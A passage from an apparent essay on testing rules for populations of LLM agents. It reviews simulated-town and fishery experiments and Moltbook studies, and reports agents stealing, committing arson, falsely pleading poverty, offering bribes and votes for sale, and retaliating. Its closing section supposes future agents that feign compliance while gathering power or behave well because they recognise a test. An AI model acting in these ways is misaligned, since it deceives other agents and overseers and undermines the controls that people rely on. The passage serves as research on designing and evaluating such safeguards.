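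Comparing two sets of laws also takes many runs. Suppose that agents overturn one set in 5 of 30 runs and the other in none. If the laws made no difference, all five overthrows would still happen under the same set about 5 per cent of the time. The result suggests that the second set lasts better, but a careful designer would want more runs before choosing between them.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions in which the laws will operate. Ten agents in one simulated pool influence one another, so they count as one run. Thirty runs on the same model also all reflect that model's tendencies, and agents running on a different model might overturn the same laws in every run.

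A designer can learn more from a single overthrow than from many runs without one. If B and C take over by exploiting a delay in password changes, the designer can fix that weakness even without knowing how often agents would find it.

### Five simulated towns

In May 2026 the company Emergence AI published *Emergence World*, which describes one of the longest experiments of this kind. Five simulated towns of ten agents each ran for up to 15 days. A paper with the same title by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who work at the company, gives more detail.

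The agents had roles such as scientist, explorer and conflict mediator, more than 120 software tools, and memories that lasted from day to day. They had to spend credits to recharge, and died if their energy reached zero. Four towns each ran on a single model. The mixed town had two agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok 4.1 Fast and three on Gemini 3 Flash.

Each town began with the same five-article constitution. It required agents to vote, tied their influence to what they contributed, and held them responsible for earlier acts even if they changed identity. They could amend it if 70 per cent of all agents agreed. The rules also prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, although the agents had tools for stealing credits, punching one another and burning buildings.

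The rules set no fixed penalties. The description of the punching tool said only that assault "may result in consequences". Victims could file complaints at a police station, and agents could vote to sanction or even delete an offender. But the prohibitions lacked the clear consequence that a law needs, so an agent deciding whether to steal could not have known what penalty to expect.

| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end | Proposals and votes |
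|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98 per cent in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 26 proposals, 27 per cent of them rejected |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | The most votes of any town, and the most disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | A few proposals, with most votes in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | Two proposals, no votes |

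The figures for proposals in the Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns come from Gizmodo, and the others come from the company. The company's figures sometimes differ between publications. Its paper reports 237 crimes by agents in the mixed town and its post reports 352, perhaps because the two used different runs or ways of counting.

The crime totals can mislead. The Grok town had far fewer crimes than the Gemini town, but both averaged about 46 a day while they lasted. The GPT-5-mini town had only two recorded crimes, but its agents failed to keep themselves alive, so the low count isn't evidence that its laws worked. The Claude town had no recorded crimes, but an audit of its credit ledger found 18 cases in which agents falsely pleaded poverty, asking others for credits while holding credits of their own. The company counted these cases separately from crimes.

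The audit also showed that letting a model count violations is risky. In the mixed town, an LLM flagged 28 statements as deceptive, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only 12. Some of the others were true reports of theft or arson. An enforcer that made the same mistake would have punished agents for reporting crimes truthfully.

Emergence AI built the simulation, counted the crimes and chose which runs to report. It says it ran each version "several times" and saw the same general pattern, but it doesn't say how many times. Its figures come from one run of each town, and a single run cannot rule out any failure rate below 95 per cent. The company has released the prompts and logs, so others can check its counts. It says it makes no causal claims about the models.

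Some of the agents' instructions also encouraged conflict. The mediator's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation, and the resource strategist's were to use its resources to win loyalty or destabilise rivals. Agents may therefore have committed some of the crimes because they were obeying their instructions, rather than because they opposed the laws. The differences between models are still interesting, since all five towns used the same roles.

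### What the mixed town adds

The mixed town is most like the pool, where A, B and C may also run on different models. Two of the town's three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes the paper counted. Crimes made up 0.4 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed town and 4.6 per cent in the town where every agent ran on Grok.

Kade, one of the two Claude agents, stole twice, while the agent with the same name and role in the all-Claude town had committed no crimes. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. That is plausible, but both thefts targeted a Gemini agent that had already burned down Kade's home twice. The all-Claude town did not show how Kade would respond to an attack, so the same disposition to retaliate could explain both results without any change in Kade's norms.

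A designer who tests each group's agents only among copies of themselves may miss how agents from different groups behave together. The designer should test the mixture of models that the real pool will have, then repeat the test with the models assigned to different groups. Without the repeat, the designer won't know whether a group attacked because of its position or its model.

### Unanimous votes and missing dissent

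The Claude town kept its institution for all 15 days and added 32 articles to its constitution. This is weak evidence of stability, because only about 7 of the 332 votes were against a proposal. Emergence AI itself says this suggests a "rubber-stamp dynamic".

The voting procedure may have hidden some disagreement. The constitution counted the proposer as a supporter, so a proposal passed as soon as six others voted for it, and the remaining three agents may never have voted. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal is consistent with this. But the agents' instructions told them not to vote for everything, so the agreement was probably not just obedience. Ten copies of one model may have judged most proposals alike.

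For the same reason, the Claude town resembles one large group more than it does A, B and C. To test whether the institution could survive opposition, a designer could give three of the ten agents goals that the laws obstruct, and enough power to overturn the laws if they won over a few others.

The other towns had more conflict, but little of it was aimed at the laws. Agents attacked one another and stole credits, which tests enforcement against individual violators. None of the study's eleven indicators measures attempts to discard the constitution, the share of crimes punished, or recovery after a crime wave.

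The audit did record failed attempts at corruption. Agents in the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, the audit confirmed only two vote purchases and no completed bribes. More persuasive agents might succeed more often, so the designer should track failed attempts as well as successful ones.

### Populations that write their own laws

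The fishery experiment comes closer to Törnberg's matched comparison. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* gave groups of five agents the power to make laws in some runs but not others, using the same eight models and starting conditions in both. When fish were plentiful, the groups reached the end without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs with lawmaking and 21 of 40 without it.

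The apparent benefit was large, but the p-value was 0.21 after correction for six comparisons, so even 80 runs did not rule out that lawmaking made no difference. When the fishery could no longer feed everyone, groups with lawmaking did not do reliably better than the others.

In the harshest conditions, only 1 of 40 lawmaking groups avoided starvation. This rose to 11 of 40 when the agents could reason at greater length, and also when the groups instead began with a reserve of 100 units. But all 11 successful groups in the reasoning version had removed members, while 10 of the 11 with a reserve kept all five. Recording only whether the groups survived would have missed this difference, so a test of the pool should also record what C has left at the end.

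Agents in the fishery had reason to oppose some laws, because a law could remove them. The group passed only 1.6 per cent of proposals whose previews named the agents they would remove. To find out why, researchers showed new voters altered versions of one law from an earlier run and collected 2,382 usable ballots. Voters approved an immediate removal 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent to be removed. They approved a removal 55 per cent of the time when it would happen later and the ballot named no one.

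Voters mostly understood what the deferred law would do, and showing them its full code did not close the gap. A and B might therefore reject a law called "cut C's share" but pass one that will cut the share of any group whose power later falls below 30 units. The designer should test both kinds of law, since a protection against the first may not work against the second.

Replaying votes like this is much quicker than running a whole society, which makes a large sample practical. But each ballot records only one decision. The agents in the replay couldn't bargain, threaten to leave or build a coalition over several days. Even in the full experiment, agents could change the laws only by passing valid programs, so no coalition could seize the fishery by force.

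Other simulations test different parts of an institution. In *Law in Silico* (2025), an LLM acts as the legislature. At set intervals it reviews agents' legal cases, particularly those that no existing law covers, and can then create, change or remove laws. Other LLM components judge violations and choose penalties. This setup could show whether laws adapt to new problems, but it is less useful for testing whether groups will accept the laws, because the agents who live under them don't vote on them.

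Pierucci and colleagues' market experiment also compared the same models under different rules, but its firms could not replace the rules or the program that enforced them.

### Agents scolding one another on Moltbook

Researchers can also observe agents outside experiments. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected the activity of 148,335 agents on Moltbook between 27 January and 28 February 2026, including more than a million posts and three million comments. They looked at how agents responded to a flood of posts for trading a digital token. These posts were short machine-readable commands and made up 57 per cent of the month's posts.

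Feng and colleagues examined 160 communities whose descriptions had nothing to do with such trading, and token posts appeared in 47 of them. The researchers found 886 posts across the 160 communities that discussed the trading, and an LLM classified 305 of these as complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities with no token posts, so agents apparently objected to a nuisance that had mainly affected others.

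Unlike a boycott, a complaint takes almost no effort and doesn't reduce the offender's resources. The study is therefore evidence that agents express shared expectations, but not that they will enforce a law when doing so takes substantial effort or resources. Nearly two-thirds of all posts on the network received no comments, so most agents that broke a norm would not have received an objection.

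In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied warnings about risky instructions in a sample of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They found instructions in 18.4 per cent of posts, and these posts were more likely than others to attract warnings in the comments. They could not tell whether any agent had followed the instructions, or whether a warning had stopped any agent from doing so.

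They also identified instructions and warnings by keywords. A post counted as an instruction if it contained a word such as "run" or "use", and a comment could count as a warning if it contained "risky" or "unsafe". A discussion of computer security is likely to contain words from both lists, even if nobody is enforcing anything. A better test would have people read a sample of the comments, then follow the agents to see whether their behaviour changed.

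Agents on Moltbook may also have little at stake. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), they work elsewhere as personal assistants, coding agents and other tools, and their operators can choose to link them to an account. An agent that others scold can go back to its main job. Its posts may also result from its instructions, and a reader can't tell from the posts alone whether they reflect the operator's wishes or the agent's.

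### Role-played dislike and real opposition

The simplest way to add opposition to a test is to tell an agent in its prompt that it thinks the laws are unfair. The result may then depend heavily on the wording. In another set of ballots in the fishery experiment, agents voted on a law that would remove one of them. When fish were too scarce to feed everyone, they accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one that told them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

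If a designer tried only one wording in A's prompt, the results might therefore depend more on that wording than on the laws. It would be better to try many wordings and report the range of results. If the laws survive when A is told in its prompt that they are unfair, but fail when A is told that it loses 20 units a day under them, the designer should plan for the failure.

An assigned character may also have little effect on what an agent does. Feng and colleagues compared Moltbook agents' descriptions of themselves with their posts. They set a threshold that only 5 per cent of random pairings would pass, and 5.8 per cent of posts passed it. The match also weakened slightly over an agent's first week. The comparison measures similarity of subject, and an agent can keep a goal without writing about it. Still, the designer shouldn't assume that an agent told to resent the laws will still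 be trying to overturn them days later.

One check is to give the agent a chance to act on its supposed dislike of the laws. The designer could let A run an extra job while no enforcer is watching, or let B suggest a plot that would benefit both. If A complains about the laws but never takes these chances, its dislike is only role-play. This check is close to Lee and colleagues' test of whether an agent has an objective of its own.

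The designer can also create opposition without telling agents how to feel. If A's agents have the task of finishing as many jobs as possible, they have a reason to oppose laws that limit how many they can run. Different tasks can give B's and C's agents reasons to oppose the laws too. The designer could also train a model to pursue a group's goal, so that the goal doesn't depend on a sentence in its prompt. Running all three kinds of opponent in matched populations would show whether the way opposition is created affects the results.

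Role-played opposition may be realistic for today's agents, which mostly get their goals from operators' instructions. A prompt telling A to maximise its share may closely resemble the real threat. It is a poorer model of a future agent with a lasting goal of its own, which might obey the laws for months while it gathered power and looked for partners, or behave well because it recognised the test. Even 15 days may be too short to reveal this.

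The tested models don't represent the strongest agents either. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models because each town required so much computing, and newer models have since overtaken them. The fishery experiment used mostly small or inexpensive models. More capable agents might enforce the laws better, but they might also find more ways to overturn them. A designer can repeat the test with several generations of models to see whether newer ones overturn the laws more often. If they do, the laws probably need changing before the next model arrives, even if current agents have never overturned them in the real pool.
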